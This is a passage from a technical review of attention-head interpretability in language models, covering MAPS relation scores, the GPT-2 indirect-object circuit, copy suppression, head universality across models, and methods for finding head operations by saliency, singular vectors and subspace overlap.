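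Methods that don't use the unembedding matrix can help distinguish between the two explanations. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted heads in Qwen3-8B by their attention patterns on logic problems. The heads it calls splitting heads were concentrated in early layers. Transmission heads, which gather information from a block of the problem at the block's last token, were mostly in middle layers. Heads that attend from the question back to the words "True" and "False" were most common from the middle into the late layers. These differences between layers can't be a side effect of vocabulary projection, so they make it more likely that early heads really do different work. However, results on logic problems may not apply to lists of capitals.

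Tan and colleagues also found the heads that matter for retrieval in the deeper layers of Qwen3-1.7B, and most of the top LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B are in late layers. Both results are based on logit contributions, so they depend on the assumption in question.

Induction heads would make a good test of the projection in MAPS. Yin and Steinhardt identified them by their attention in 12 models and found them in the early-middle layers, slightly shallower than function vector heads. Induction heads copy, so if MAPS gave those in lower layers worse copying scores than equally effective ones in higher layers, the gap would show how much the projection misses. Until someone runs a test like this, low MAPS scores in early layers are weak evidence that the operation is absent.

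### Heads with several operations

Many heads carry out more than one relation. In GPT-2 xl, the head counts for all 18 relations add up to 435, but the model has 250 distinct relation heads, so each carries out at least 1.7 relations on average.

Elhelo and Geva group the relations into four categories: algorithmic (such as copying and first letters), knowledge, linguistic and translation. They report the share of classified heads with relations from more than one category. This share excludes some heads with multiple relations, such as a head that supplies both capitals and languages, because both relations are in the knowledge category.

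| Model | Share of classified heads in more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

They conclude that smaller models tend to put more operations on one head, with Llama-3.1 8B as an exception. The table doesn't support this well, though it is plausible because a small model has fewer heads. The share is the same for both sizes of Pythia and for both sizes of Llama. It changes only between families, which also differ in training data, vocabulary and the relations tested. GPT-2 xl and Phi-2 have 18 relations but Pythia has only 15, so a Pythia head has fewer chances to fall into a second category. Llama has no list for following years, a relation with 47 heads in GPT-2 xl. Applying MAPS to all the sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, would test the effect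 of size much better.

Between 20% and 36% of the classified heads in each model suppress the targets of at least one relation. Some do so very consistently. In Pythia 12B, one head has a suppression score of 1.00 for names, meaning that for each of the 113 names on the list, the head would lower that name more than any other token. The best name-copying head in the same model scores only 0.65. Suppression is more common relative to promotion in Llama. Over all relations, both Llama models have about one case of suppression for every two of promotion, compared with about one for every four in GPT-2 xl.

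### Heads that share keys and values

Llama-3.1 uses grouped-query attention. Groups of four heads in the 8B model and eight in the 70B model share key and value weights, which saves memory. A head's OV matrix is the product of its value weights and its output weights, so within a group only the second factor differs:

W_OV (one head) = W_V (shared by the group) × W_O (the head's own)

All the heads in a group therefore extract the same 128 numbers from the vector at "France". If the shared value weights discard the information needed to identify the capital, no head in the group can supply it. If the weights keep that information, each head can use it differently, and one might raise the score of "Paris" while another lowers it.

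Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group in Llama often carry out the same relations or suppress the same targets, but they don't give a figure. Relation heads are concentrated in certain layers anyway, so the right comparison would be with heads in the same layer but a different group.

Sharing also affects what the counts mean. The 26 heads for capitals in Llama-3.1 70B could belong to as many as 26 groups or as few as four. With four groups, the model would have only four separate ways of reading the relevant information about a country, and the count of 26 would overstate how widely it spreads the operation. Reporting the number of groups alongside the number of heads would avoid this. Elhelo and Geva suggest that grouping may also explain why so few heads in Llama-3.1 8B span several categories.

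### Whether different models have the same operations

The highest score for a given relation is similar across models, so Elhelo and Geva argue that models encode relations to similar degrees despite different architectures and training data. They take this as support for the universality hypothesis, that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. A weak form of the hypothesis is only that models learn the same operations, while a strong form is that they also use matching heads to carry them out.

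The top scores give reasonable support to the weak form. For capitals, the best head scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in four of the five models with published figures, and homophones score poorly everywhere. Across the 14 relations tested in every family, the top scores of Pythia 6.9B correlate at 0.83 with those of GPT-2 xl and 0.84 with those of Llama-3.1 70B. The correlation is weaker between GPT-2 xl and the Llama models, at 0.55 for the 70B model and 0.40 for the 8B model, partly because of large differences on individual relations. For example, the best head for past tenses scores 0.28 in GPT-2 xl and 0.81 in Llama-3.1 70B.

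Some of this agreement comes from the lists rather than the models. For example, the strict list of synonyms lowers every model's score, which raises the correlation. The top score also doesn't measure how many heads are involved. GPT-2 xl and Llama-3.1 8B both have a strong name-copying head, but one model has 71 heads that pass and the other has three.

Studies that use other measures also find the same kinds of head in different model families. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour words just because they appeared earlier in the prompt. In Llama, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, separate searches for the heads involved in each subtype of relation found nearly all the same core heads within each model. Each model has a core of heads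 shared across subtypes, but these cores need not match head by head from one model to another.

The strong form does worse, even when the only difference between two models is the random numbers that training starts from. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small architectures with two to 12 layers, repeating each one 50 times or, for the 12-layer models, five times. To see whether a head reappeared, they compared its attention pattern on 100 prompts with those of all the heads in the same layer of another copy, and kept the best match:

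stability = average, over the other copies, of the best match's cosine similarity

If a head's best matches in three other copies had similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability would be the average, 0.7. In one eight-layer architecture, the average stability of heads was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and this drop in stability was larger in models with more layers. Training with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, substantially raised stability in the deeper models and hardly changed performance.

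Part of the dip may arise because heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. Bali and colleagues also found that these heads resemble others in their own layer less than heads in early and late layers do. A head that resembles all the others in its layer will have a close match in almost any copy, so high stability in the first layer doesn't show that particular heads recur. Subtracting the similarity expected from a randomly chosen head in the same layer would correct for this.

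The measure also covers only where heads attend. Two heads with different attention patterns could still both have OV matrices that turn countries into capitals, so unstable attention is compatible with MAPS's findings. But this instability makes it risky to assume that a head found in the middle of one model will have a counterpart in another.

Heads that do simple operations are easier to find again in other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from several random starts. These heads developed most similarly in models of the same size. In larger models, they appeared earlier in training and attended more strongly to the previous token by the end.

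The broadest comparison, by Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, covers 67 models from 38 families. They multiplied the attention each head gives a token by the length of the vector the head writes from that token. Summing these products over all heads shows how much the whole model draws on each token, and summing them over all tokens shows each head's share of the total. Heads in one model don't correspond to particular heads in another, so for the second measure Maiorca and colleagues compared models by ten bands of layers.

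| What they compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Use of each token, one model and the average of the others, same document | 0.87 |
| The same, but with a different document | 0.02 |
| Shares by depth, one model on two halves of the documents | 0.99 |
| Shares by depth, models with different architectures | 0.37 |

The words that matter in a text are therefore much the same across models, but the models divide the work among their layers differently. The agreement about words is not evidence for universal heads, because Maiorca and colleagues found a similar pattern in how strongly each word influenced the output of Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention heads. The low correlation between architectures doesn't rule out shared operations, because it measures how much heads write, not what they write. Two models could both have good heads for capitals at different depths.

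The importance of a type of head can also change with model size. The gap in importance between function vector heads and induction heads widens in larger models, which Yin and Steinhardt see as a challenge to strong versions of universality.

The weak form is therefore much better supported than the strong one. Elhelo and Geva analysed only one trained copy of each model, so MAPS has not yet been used to test either form across repeated training runs. Applying it to the Pythia copies trained from different random starts would show whether the number and depth of heads for a relation stay the same when only the random start changes.

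## Heads that earlier circuit studies left out

Before MAPS, circuit studies had found heads that copy names in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and heads that supply capitals in GPT-2 medium. When Elhelo and Geva ran MAPS on both models, it found nearly all of these heads, along with dozens of others whose weights carry out the same operations.

### Tracing the name circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues identified their 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" is the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. They generated the sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names. One person gives the other something in 13 templates and speaks to the other after an argument in the remaining two.

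They found the circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a head's direct effect on one later part of the model. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, they did the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Replace the tested head's output at the last word with its output from the copy, and hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
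3. Measure how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" changes.

Unlike in ordinary activation patching, Wang and colleagues held the outputs of later heads fixed, so a change to one head's output reached the answer only through the residual stream and the MLPs. To measure one head's effect on another, they let the change alter only the second head's queries, keys or values. They then ran the model again with the altered vectors and let everything later be recomputed.

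Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the answer. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 reduced the lead of "Mary", the right name, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, so these two heads had been lowering it. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that affect 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and continued backwards to the first layer. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the sentence about the store |
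|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
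| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names, and matter more once the name movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

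lead of "Mary" ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it comes from a random name. When both are reversed, the formula predicts a lead of −3.30. The measured lead was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal, so the circuit relies mostly on the repeated name's position.

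Wang and colleagues use a weight-based test, the copy score, to check whether a head copies names. They reversed the sign of the OV matrix to test the negative name movers, which scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Elhelo and Geva use a similar reversal in MAPS to search the whole model for suppression heads, while Wang and colleagues used the score to confirm what heads already in the circuit do.

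### Movers and capital heads in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues repeated the path patching in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and found the same kinds of head. The most important movers include 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5. The main difference is a negative head, 19.1. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, but 19.1 attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of that name, which helps the model answer correctly. Measured by path patching, it contributes more to the right name's lead than any other head.

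They also traced how the model completes prompts such as "The capital of France is", using 47 countries whose names and capitals are single tokens. Early MLPs, especially the first, build up information at "France". Seven heads (14.7, 15.0, 16.2, 19.15, 20.6, 20.12 and 21.12) then attend from the last word to "France" and raise the score of "Paris".

Head 19.15 also copies names in the sentences about two people and colours in the task about coloured objects, but each circuit shows only one of these jobs. The head's bias towards "brown" causes a large share of the errors in the colour task.

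### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when its first choice is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general function. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
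2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. This is the same calculation as a MAPS suppression score for copying with k = 10, but over the whole vocabulary instead of a list.

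To test the QK matrix, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. In 95.7% of cases, the head matched the query most strongly with the same token. They warn that the test is idealised because real queries contain more than this one direction.

They also measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict. They replaced the rest with an average and calculated

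share explained = 1 − (shift in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (shift in predictions with the head's whole direct effect averaged out)

Copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If averaging out the head's direct effect shifted the predictions by 1, keeping only copy suppression would leave a shift of about 0.23. The account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

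In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. "Negative name mover" accurately describes this behavior, but the head suppresses most other words in the same way. The head also looks harmful on this task, although it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. When McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium, the two that stood out most were among the three heads that most oppose the right name.

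### What MAPS found in the same models

In GPT-2 small, MAPS classified all three name movers as name-copying heads and both negative name movers as suppression heads for names. It also found 21 other heads that copy names. Six of these were among the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues listed, so 15 were new. MAPS missed the other two backups, one of which Elhelo and Geva call a backup negative mover. That head is probably 9.7, the only backup that Wang and colleagues describe as writing negatively.

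These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text says MAPS found 25 additional heads in GPT-2 small, and the paper does not explain the difference.

In GPT-2 medium, the appendix reports 31 additional heads for copying names and 15 for capitals, which add up to the 46 in the main text. MAPS also found all the capital heads in Merullo and colleagues' circuit and all the movers that Elhelo and Geva counted. Elhelo and Geva left out five heads that a diagram in Merullo and colleagues' paper labels as movers, because they could find no explanation for the label. MAPS might not have found every mover if they had included those five.

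Including the three name movers, GPT-2 small has 24 name-copying heads out of 144 by the appendix's count, or one in six. GPT-2 xl has 71 out of 1,200, or about one in 17. Some of the 24 may be weak, because a head passes the 15% threshold if its weights rank the right name first for just 20 of the 132 names in the GPT-2 list.

As a control, Wang and colleagues report that an average head has a copy score of less than 20%, which is compatible with a large number of heads that copy names. If 24 heads copied every name and the other 120 copied none, the average would be 17%. Many heads that each copy a few names could produce the same average, so this is only a hint. Ranking all 144 heads by copy score would have shown which was the case.

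The heads in the circuits also perform other operations. Elhelo and Geva found several more relations in each of the five name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, many of the movers can also supply the following year, or a country's capital or language.

### One task and one kind of prompt

Wang and colleagues ranked heads by how much they changed the lead of "Mary" over "John". This measure misses a head that copies both names equally, because the head raises both scores by the same amount and leaves the lead unchanged. Two of the backup heads, 10.2 and 11.9, behave almost this way. They attend equally to both names and copy both, and Wang and colleagues noticed them only when they repeated the search without the name movers.

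The prompts also limit which heads the search can find. Every sentence has two people with single-token first names, and the search for name movers covers only what heads write at the last word. A head that copies names in a list or a dialogue might have no measurable effect on these prompts.

Wang and colleagues also tested prompts with a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", inserted between the two parts of the original sentence, so that both names occurred twice. The right name's average lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

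When "Mary" was repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original circuit does not cover. Wang and colleagues did not search for name-copying heads again on these prompts, so the test shows that a small change in wording alters what known heads do, but not whether it brings in new ones.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also tested GPT-2 small on this task, with prompts that varied the names, places, objects and sentence templates. The model got 79.7% right, far below the 99.3% in the original study. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name scored higher than the other name, even if a third word scored higher than both. The 2026 paper analyses sparse features, which are patterns in the model's activations, so it does not show whether different heads copy the name in different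 templates.

### Attention that does not reach the name

Head 8.11 is the clearest example of a head whose copying depends on the prompt. The table shows its scores converted to approximate numbers of names.

| How Elhelo and Geva scored head 8.11 | Score | Names out of 132 |
|---|---|---|
| From its weights | 0.88 | 116 |
| On "This is a document about", followed by a name | 0.23 | 30 |
| On "John-> John; Donna-> Donna;", followed by a name and an arrow | 0.92 | 121 |

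The OV matrix is the same in all three rows, so the difference between the two prompts must come from what the head reads. Elhelo and Geva attribute this difference to how much attention the name receives. That is the most likely explanation, but they don't report the attention weights. Earlier heads could also have moved information about the name to the arrow's position, and head 8.11 could read it there without attending to the name itself. Comparing the head's attention patterns on the two prompts would show which happens.

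Head 8.11's layer may help explain why it is not in the name circuit. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, after all four S-inhibition heads. Head 8.11 is in the same layer as 8.6 and 8.10, so of those four it can receive signals only from 7.3 and 7.9. Even if it attended to names in the sentence about the store, it would have less information than the name movers for choosing "Mary" over "John", and would probably add less to the lead. Patching the path from 7.3 and 7.9 to the queries of head 8.11 would test this.

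Scores based on attention can miss retrieval heads that help produce an answer without attending to its words.

### Compensation by other heads

A head can also be missing from a circuit because other heads already perform its function, as with the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues partly explain why these heads take over only once the name movers are removed. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers increases their attention to it. Negative heads instead attend more to a name that the name movers are copying, so they suppress it less when the name movers are removed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, head 10.7 even began to favour the right name slightly.

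Wang and colleagues kept eight backup heads because each had an effect of more than 2% after the removal, a cutoff they call arbitrary. They left out any head just below the cutoff and any head that would start copying only if the backups were removed too.

Their completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, gives evidence independent of MAPS that the circuit leaves something out. When they removed random heads or a whole class of heads, the correct name's lead was similar in the two. But when they searched for the sets of heads that would make the two differ most, the difference in lead reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's normal lead. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

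The full model must therefore have other components that matter when certain heads are missing. These could be heads outside the circuit, or heads in the circuit acting at positions the circuit doesn't include. The test does not identify these components or show that they copy names.

### Ability and use

A circuit should contain the components a model uses for a task. Wang and colleagues checked that each of their 26 heads made a difference of at least 1% of the normal lead in some setting. By that standard, adding a head that can copy names but isn't used for the task would make the circuit worse, so leaving it out is not an oversight.

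This is a fair defence of the circuit, and Elhelo and Geva partly accept it. They write that the additional heads may play no part in these circuits and may become active in related tasks. But in their abstract they say that earlier studies overlooked such heads. That is accurate only if the goal is to find which heads can copy names, which the circuit was not designed to show.

The simplifications in MAPS are unlikely to be the only reason that the heads Wang and colleagues had not classified look like name copiers. When Elhelo and Geva held attention on the name, these heads' static and dynamic scores had a correlation of 0.94.

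The correlation doesn't show that the heads copy names in normal use, because the experiment supplies attention that they may lack. It also ignores the level of the scores, so it would be 1 even if every head copied exactly half as many names in the run as its weights suggest. Head 8.11 copies names with its own attention on at least one prompt. Elhelo and Geva expect other heads to do so on suitable prompts, but give no results for them.

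The correlation also doesn't show that the model depends on these heads. The closest evidence comes from GPT-2 xl, where removing the 133 heads with the highest name-copying scores lowered accuracy on the arrow prompt from 0.76 to zero, while removing 133 random heads left it at 0.65. But those 133 heads include all the strongest copiers and many below the threshold, so the result doesn't show whether the model depends on heads like the 15 new ones in GPT-2 small. Removing only those 15 and rerunning the arrow prompt would test this directly.

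Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium shows that an idle head can still have a useful ability. In the colour task, it attends mostly to the first token and usually gives the colours less than 5% of its attention. It contributes about 1% of the right colour's lead over the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced it to attend to the two wrong colours, it lowered those colours' scores, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1% with no change to any other head's attention. They had to know the right answer to choose where the head should attend, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could direct the head there by itself.

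## Finding operations that no list contains

A search through a list of relations can find only the operations on that list. In GPT-2 xl, 950 of the 1,200 heads fall below the threshold for all 18 relations that Elhelo and Geva tested. Some of these heads may do nothing that token pairs can express, but others probably carry out relations missing from the list. To find those, a researcher has to start from the head and work out what it does.

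### The tokens a head changes most

The table M, with one row per token, is far too large to read. Dar and colleagues looked at the highest entries in the whole table. Elhelo and Geva point out that tokens with long embedding vectors tend to get high scores whatever the head does, and that the highest entries may all come from one or two rows. They therefore choose the rows first, using a saliency ratio for each token t:

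saliency(t) = ‖e_t · W_OV‖ / ‖e_t‖

Here e_t is the token's embedding, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. If an embedding has length 4 and the head's output for it has length 2, the token's saliency is 0.5. A token whose embedding has length 1 and whose output has length 0.9 has a higher saliency, 0.9, even though its output is shorter. The two ways of choosing entries give very different results. In GPT-2 xl, only about 1% of the entries on either list are on both.

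The rest of the procedure is automatic:

1. Keep the 30 tokens with the highest saliency.
2. For each one, list the five tokens with the highest scores in its row of M.
3. Give the 30 short lists to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and ask it to describe the clearest pattern or answer "Unclear".

Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. They examined 107 of the heads with patterns and classed 38% as semantic, 36% as algorithmic (such as capitalising a word) and 26% as linguistic (such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition").

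Few people would have thought to list some of these operations. Head 15.3 in Pythia 6.9B links historical figures to years, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943 and "Edison" to 1920. Head 22.13 links medical terms to parts of the body, such as "ACL" to "knee" and "psori", the beginning of "psoriasis", to "skin". Head 26.2 in GPT-2 xl responds to "Jedi", "Klingon" and "Skyrim" by promoting other words from science fiction and fantasy. This last operation is closer to a topic than to a function with one right answer, so a list of pairs would be a poor way to find it.

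Five graduate students checked the descriptions for a random sample of 272 heads. They counted a pattern as real if it was apparent in at least 20 of the 30 lists. For 80% of the heads, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its errors, it described a pattern that the students could not see.

These figures imply that GPT-4o made about 54 errors, and in about 47 of them it described a pattern that wasn't there. If it described patterns for 62% of the sample, or about 170 heads, then roughly a quarter of its descriptions had no visible pattern behind them. It described a pattern for 95% of the heads that had one, and the students rated fewer than 2% of those descriptions as poor. An answer of "Unclear" is therefore more trustworthy than a description. Running the same steps on the random matrices that Elhelo and Geva used to test their threshold would show how often GPT-4o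 describes patterns in heads that learned nothing.

A description can also fit the 30 lists but be wrong about the head. The lists contain only tokens that the head promotes, so they could be misleading for a suppression head. Thirty tokens are also less than a thousandth of the vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva found that saliency is more concentrated on particular tokens in some early layers than in later ones, so the top 30 probably represent later heads less well. If a head performs two operations, the description may cover only the one that produces longer outputs.

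### Turning a description into a relation

Head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B is a good example of a description that a researcher could test. These are five of its salient tokens:

| Source token | Five highest-scoring targets |
|---|---|
| weeks | months, month, summer, season, year |
| week | month, months, month, months, season |
| month | year, Year, year, Year, yearly |
| years | decade, decades, aging, century, life |
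| overnight | month, week, weeks, acci, months |

GPT-4o described the head as linking periods of time to longer ones. Elhelo and Geva print ten rows whose source is a unit of time, and in all ten the top target is the next longer unit. Repeated targets are the same word with and without a space in front.

To search the rest of the model for this operation, a researcher would write it as pairs, such as (week, month), (month, year) and (year, decade), and compute the static relation score for every head. Pairing plurals with singular targets may work better, because a pair like (months, years) might count as a miss. In the table, the head's top five for "months" are all forms of "year" or "yearly", and "years" is not among them.

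A harder problem is that there are few units of time. Only eight, from "second" to "decade", have an obvious next unit. Adding plural and capitalised forms gives at most 32 pairs, barely above the 30 that MAPS requires, and these variants are not independent evidence.

The value of k matters too. "Year" is among the top five targets for "weeks", so with k = 10 the head could get a hit even if the list wrongly paired "weeks" with "year". The score would then show that the head promotes longer periods, but not that it picks the next one. Setting k to 1, as Elhelo and Geva do for copying in Pythia, would be a better test.

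The score for head 16.11 would be partly circular, because the pairs are based on its output. Pairs whose first word is not among its 30 salient tokens would avoid this. For example, if "minute" and "hour" are not among them, (minute, hour) and (hour, day) would be fair tests. The whole list would be a fair test for every other head.

### Splitting a head into directions

The saliency procedure gives each head a single description, but many heads have several operations. One way to separate them is to split the head's matrices into simple parts, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. For the OV matrix, this gives

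output = ω₁ (x · v₁) o₁ + ω₂ (x · v₂) o₂ + …

where x is the vector that the head reads. Each part measures how far x points along a reading direction v and writes that amount along a writing direction o. The directions are the singular vectors, and the numbers ω, which set the strength of each part, are the singular values. The QK matrix splits in a similar way:

attention score = λ₁ (x · q₁)(y · k₁) + λ₂ (x · q₂)(y · k₂) + …

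Here x is the vector at the position that attends and y is the vector at a position it might attend to. If λ₁ is 5, and x has a component of 2 along q₁ and y has a component of 3 along k₁, the first part adds 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 to the score. It also adds 30 if the components are −2 and −3, so one part can match two unrelated kinds of token, one with positive components and one with negative components.

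Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to GPT-2 small. They gave each singular direction a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to keep the model's predictions on a task close to the original while making most of the weights small. For sentences like the Mary and John ones, they could discard about 91% of the directions. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and the reduced model's answers matched the original's 77% of the time. On a task that required comparing numbers, they matched only 33% of the time.

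They then looked at the directions with high weights in head 9.6, one of the three name movers. Its strongest direction responds to the first token of the text, whatever it is. The seventh separates people from actions. In a sentence about Jerry and Mary, it gave the two names about +2.8 and the verbs "went" and "gave" about −4.3 and −4.2. The 28th responds to names in general, and more strongly to the first mention of "Kevin" (5.2) than to the second (2.1). Scoring this head against a list containing only name copying would give it a high score but miss these distinctions.

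Ahmad and colleagues caution that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate operations, and that their weights do not show what each direction causes. Their evidence comes from one small model.

### Automatic labels for singular vectors

In 2022, Millidge and Black projected singular vectors onto the vocabulary and asked a language model to interpret the results. Elhelo and Geva note that this approach doesn't consider which inputs lead to which outputs. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), Cho, Yang and colleagues instead look for passages in which the vector at some position points strongly along a given singular vector. A language model explains what these passages have in common, then uses its explanation to predict which other passages will have the same effect. An F1 score measures how well the predictions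 match, and random guessing would score 0.143.

Researchers labelled the top three singular vectors of the QK and OV matrices for every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In head 11.25, one query direction responds to words about festivals, and the matching key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. Two of the head's reading directions in the OV matrix respond to Christmas and to Halloween. When "pumpkin" comes after "Halloween", the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween" and can pass on the information that this is a Halloween pumpkin. Setting the singular value for that pair of query and key directions to zero disrupted this attention. The same head also has singular vectors for position, which a single label such as "Halloween head" would leave out.

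This method can describe why a head attends where it does, which MAPS does not. It also doesn't require the head's output to resemble a next-token prediction, so it may work better in early layers. For example, it found a direction in head 2.11 that responds to "pre" and "post" in legal and procedural text, with an F1 score of 1.00.

However, a high F1 score is weak evidence that a direction matters. Cho and colleagues warn that automatic labelling can produce plausible explanations even for random directions, so they judge whether a singular vector matters by its importance within the weights and by the effect of removing it from the model. They suggest that the many singular vectors that scored zero may have abstract functions that a description based on the literal text does not capture, but a zero could also mean that the direction has no single meaning.

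### When singular vectors match features

The singular vectors of a matrix are always at right angles to one another, but a head's operations may not be. The decomposition is also ambiguous when two singular values are equal. If a head reads "Mary" along one direction and "John" along another, with the same singular value for both, the decomposition could equally well return "Mary plus John" and "Mary minus John", because both pairs of directions give the same matrix. A labeller would then have to explain two mixtures.

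Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when singular vectors match features well. A feature is a direction that a model uses to represent a concept. They built a small model with 20 directly observable features in a 10-dimensional space, and trained a head to attend when one chosen feature was in the attending token and another was in the attended token. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, whose singular vectors pointed along those two features.

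They also proved that this match is exact for a single pair of features if the full set of features is spread evenly in all directions. If some directions are crowded, the singular vectors tilt away from the features. The tilt was modest in their experiments. The average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75, even with crowding near the highest level they estimated for GPT-2. When the head had to respond to 20 pairs, the features it used became perpendicular to one another during training, so all 20 pairs could match. If there were more pairs than the head had dimensions, some pairs had to share dimensions.

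No one can see a real model's features in this way, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence. If singular vectors match features, and only a few features make a head attend to a token, then a few parts of the QK decomposition should account for most of the attention score. They checked the heads in the name circuits of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In Pythia, one to four parts typically accounted for how much the attended token's score exceeded the average of the others. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same. Some heads did not show it strongly even without the rotation.

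The largest contributions often came from parts with some of the smallest singular values. A part with a small singular value can matter if the tokens extend far along its directions, and the 28th direction of head 9.6 also had a meaningful role. This is a serious problem for labelling only the top three parts, as Cho and colleagues did. Doing so saves work but may leave out the operations that a head uses most on a given text. Franco and colleagues also studied only the QK matrix, so their results don't show that the singular vectors of the OV matrix match features.

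### Comparing heads by their subspaces

Some heads mainly serve other heads, and their operations may be hard to see in any list of words. Yamagiwa and colleagues look for them by comparing the directions that one head writes along with the directions that a later head reads. Each set of directions forms a subspace, which is a flat region such as a line or plane inside a larger space. Their measure, the projection kernel, is

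overlap = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ_m

The angles θ are measured between pairs of directions, one from each subspace, starting with the closest pair. Two planes that share a line and otherwise meet at 60 degrees have an overlap of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. For heads in GPT-2 small, the overlap can range from 0 to 64.

Random subspaces of this size have an average overlap of 5.3. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a formula that gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so an overlap of 6 would be very unlikely by chance. But they advise against using the formula as a strict significance test, because even the trained weights that most resemble random ones have a different spread.

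The projection kernel treats all directions equally, whereas the composition score, an earlier measure proposed by Elhage and colleagues, gives more weight to the directions along which a head acts most strongly. In a two-layer model, the projection kernel clearly linked the strongest induction head to both of the main heads that attend to the previous token, while the composition score did so for only one. In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel also recovered the known connection from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6.

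Using the measure, Yamagiwa and colleagues found an operation they had not been looking for. The hub head 4.7 writes for many later heads and reads along directions that many earlier heads write to. They guessed that it might pass information along at a single position, and its attention pattern supported this, since it attends mostly to its own position. Such a head is called an identity head. MAPS would class this behavior as attention and leave it out. It is still unclear what head 4.7 adds, because the residual stream already carries information from one layer to the next.

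An overlap does not identify the operation two heads share, and it is unsafe to copy a label from one head to another just because their weights are similar. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether pairs of heads from the same class, such as two induction heads, have more similar weights than other pairs. When they ranked pairs by similarity, a same-class pair came above another pair about 81% of the time on average. But same-class pairs are so rare that they were still a small minority near the top of the ranking, with an average precision of about 0.05.

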